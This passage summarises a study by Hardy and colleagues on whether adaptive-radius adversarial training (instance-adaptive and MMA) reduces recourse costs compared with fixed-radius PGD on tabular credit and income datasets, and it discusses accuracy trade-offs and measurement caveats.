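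Hardy and colleagues tested whether adaptive radii reduce this conflict. They used three tabular datasets: incomes of 48,842 people, credit records of 9,871 home-equity borrowers, and credit records of 150,000 other people. On each dataset, they trained seven small networks: one with ordinary training, one with instance-adaptive training, one with MMA, and four with PGD at fixed radii from 0.05 to 0.2. They then used three methods to search for recourse for 1,000 rejected cases. The first samples points at growing distances from the case, the second follows gradients, and the third searches the compressed codes of an autoencoder so that the suggested changes resemble real data.

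Recourse required smaller changes with both adaptive methods than with the fixed-radius models. With MMA, the changes were close in size to those for the ordinary network. The changes found by the sampling method also produced profiles closer to those of real people with the favourable outcome, which suggests that fewer of them merely exploited flaws in the model.

A fair comparison again requires models with equal clean accuracy. Instance-adaptive training lowered accuracy about as much as a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1, so its advantage over a radius of 0.2 is weak evidence that the adaptation itself helps. Fixed-radius models were more robust within their training radius, but their robustness fell faster beyond it.

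The MMA result is the most surprising, and Hardy and colleagues call for further research on it. The MMA model's distances to the decision boundary closely resembled the ordinary network's, although PGD succeeded less often against the MMA model. This could hardly happen if both measurements were exact and covered the same inputs in the same norm. Recourse costs covered only rejected cases and used ℓ2 distances, which may explain part of the difference. PGD may also have missed adversarial examples, as it did for MMA on images, and the study did not use AutoAttack.

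The distances are only a rough measure of how hard recourse is for a person. Equal numerical changes in income and in the number of open accounts may require very different effort, and nobody can lower their age. A lender could apply the same procedure with an ellipsoid whose axes reflect how hard each change is, as long as the lender fixes the axes before training and uses them for every model.
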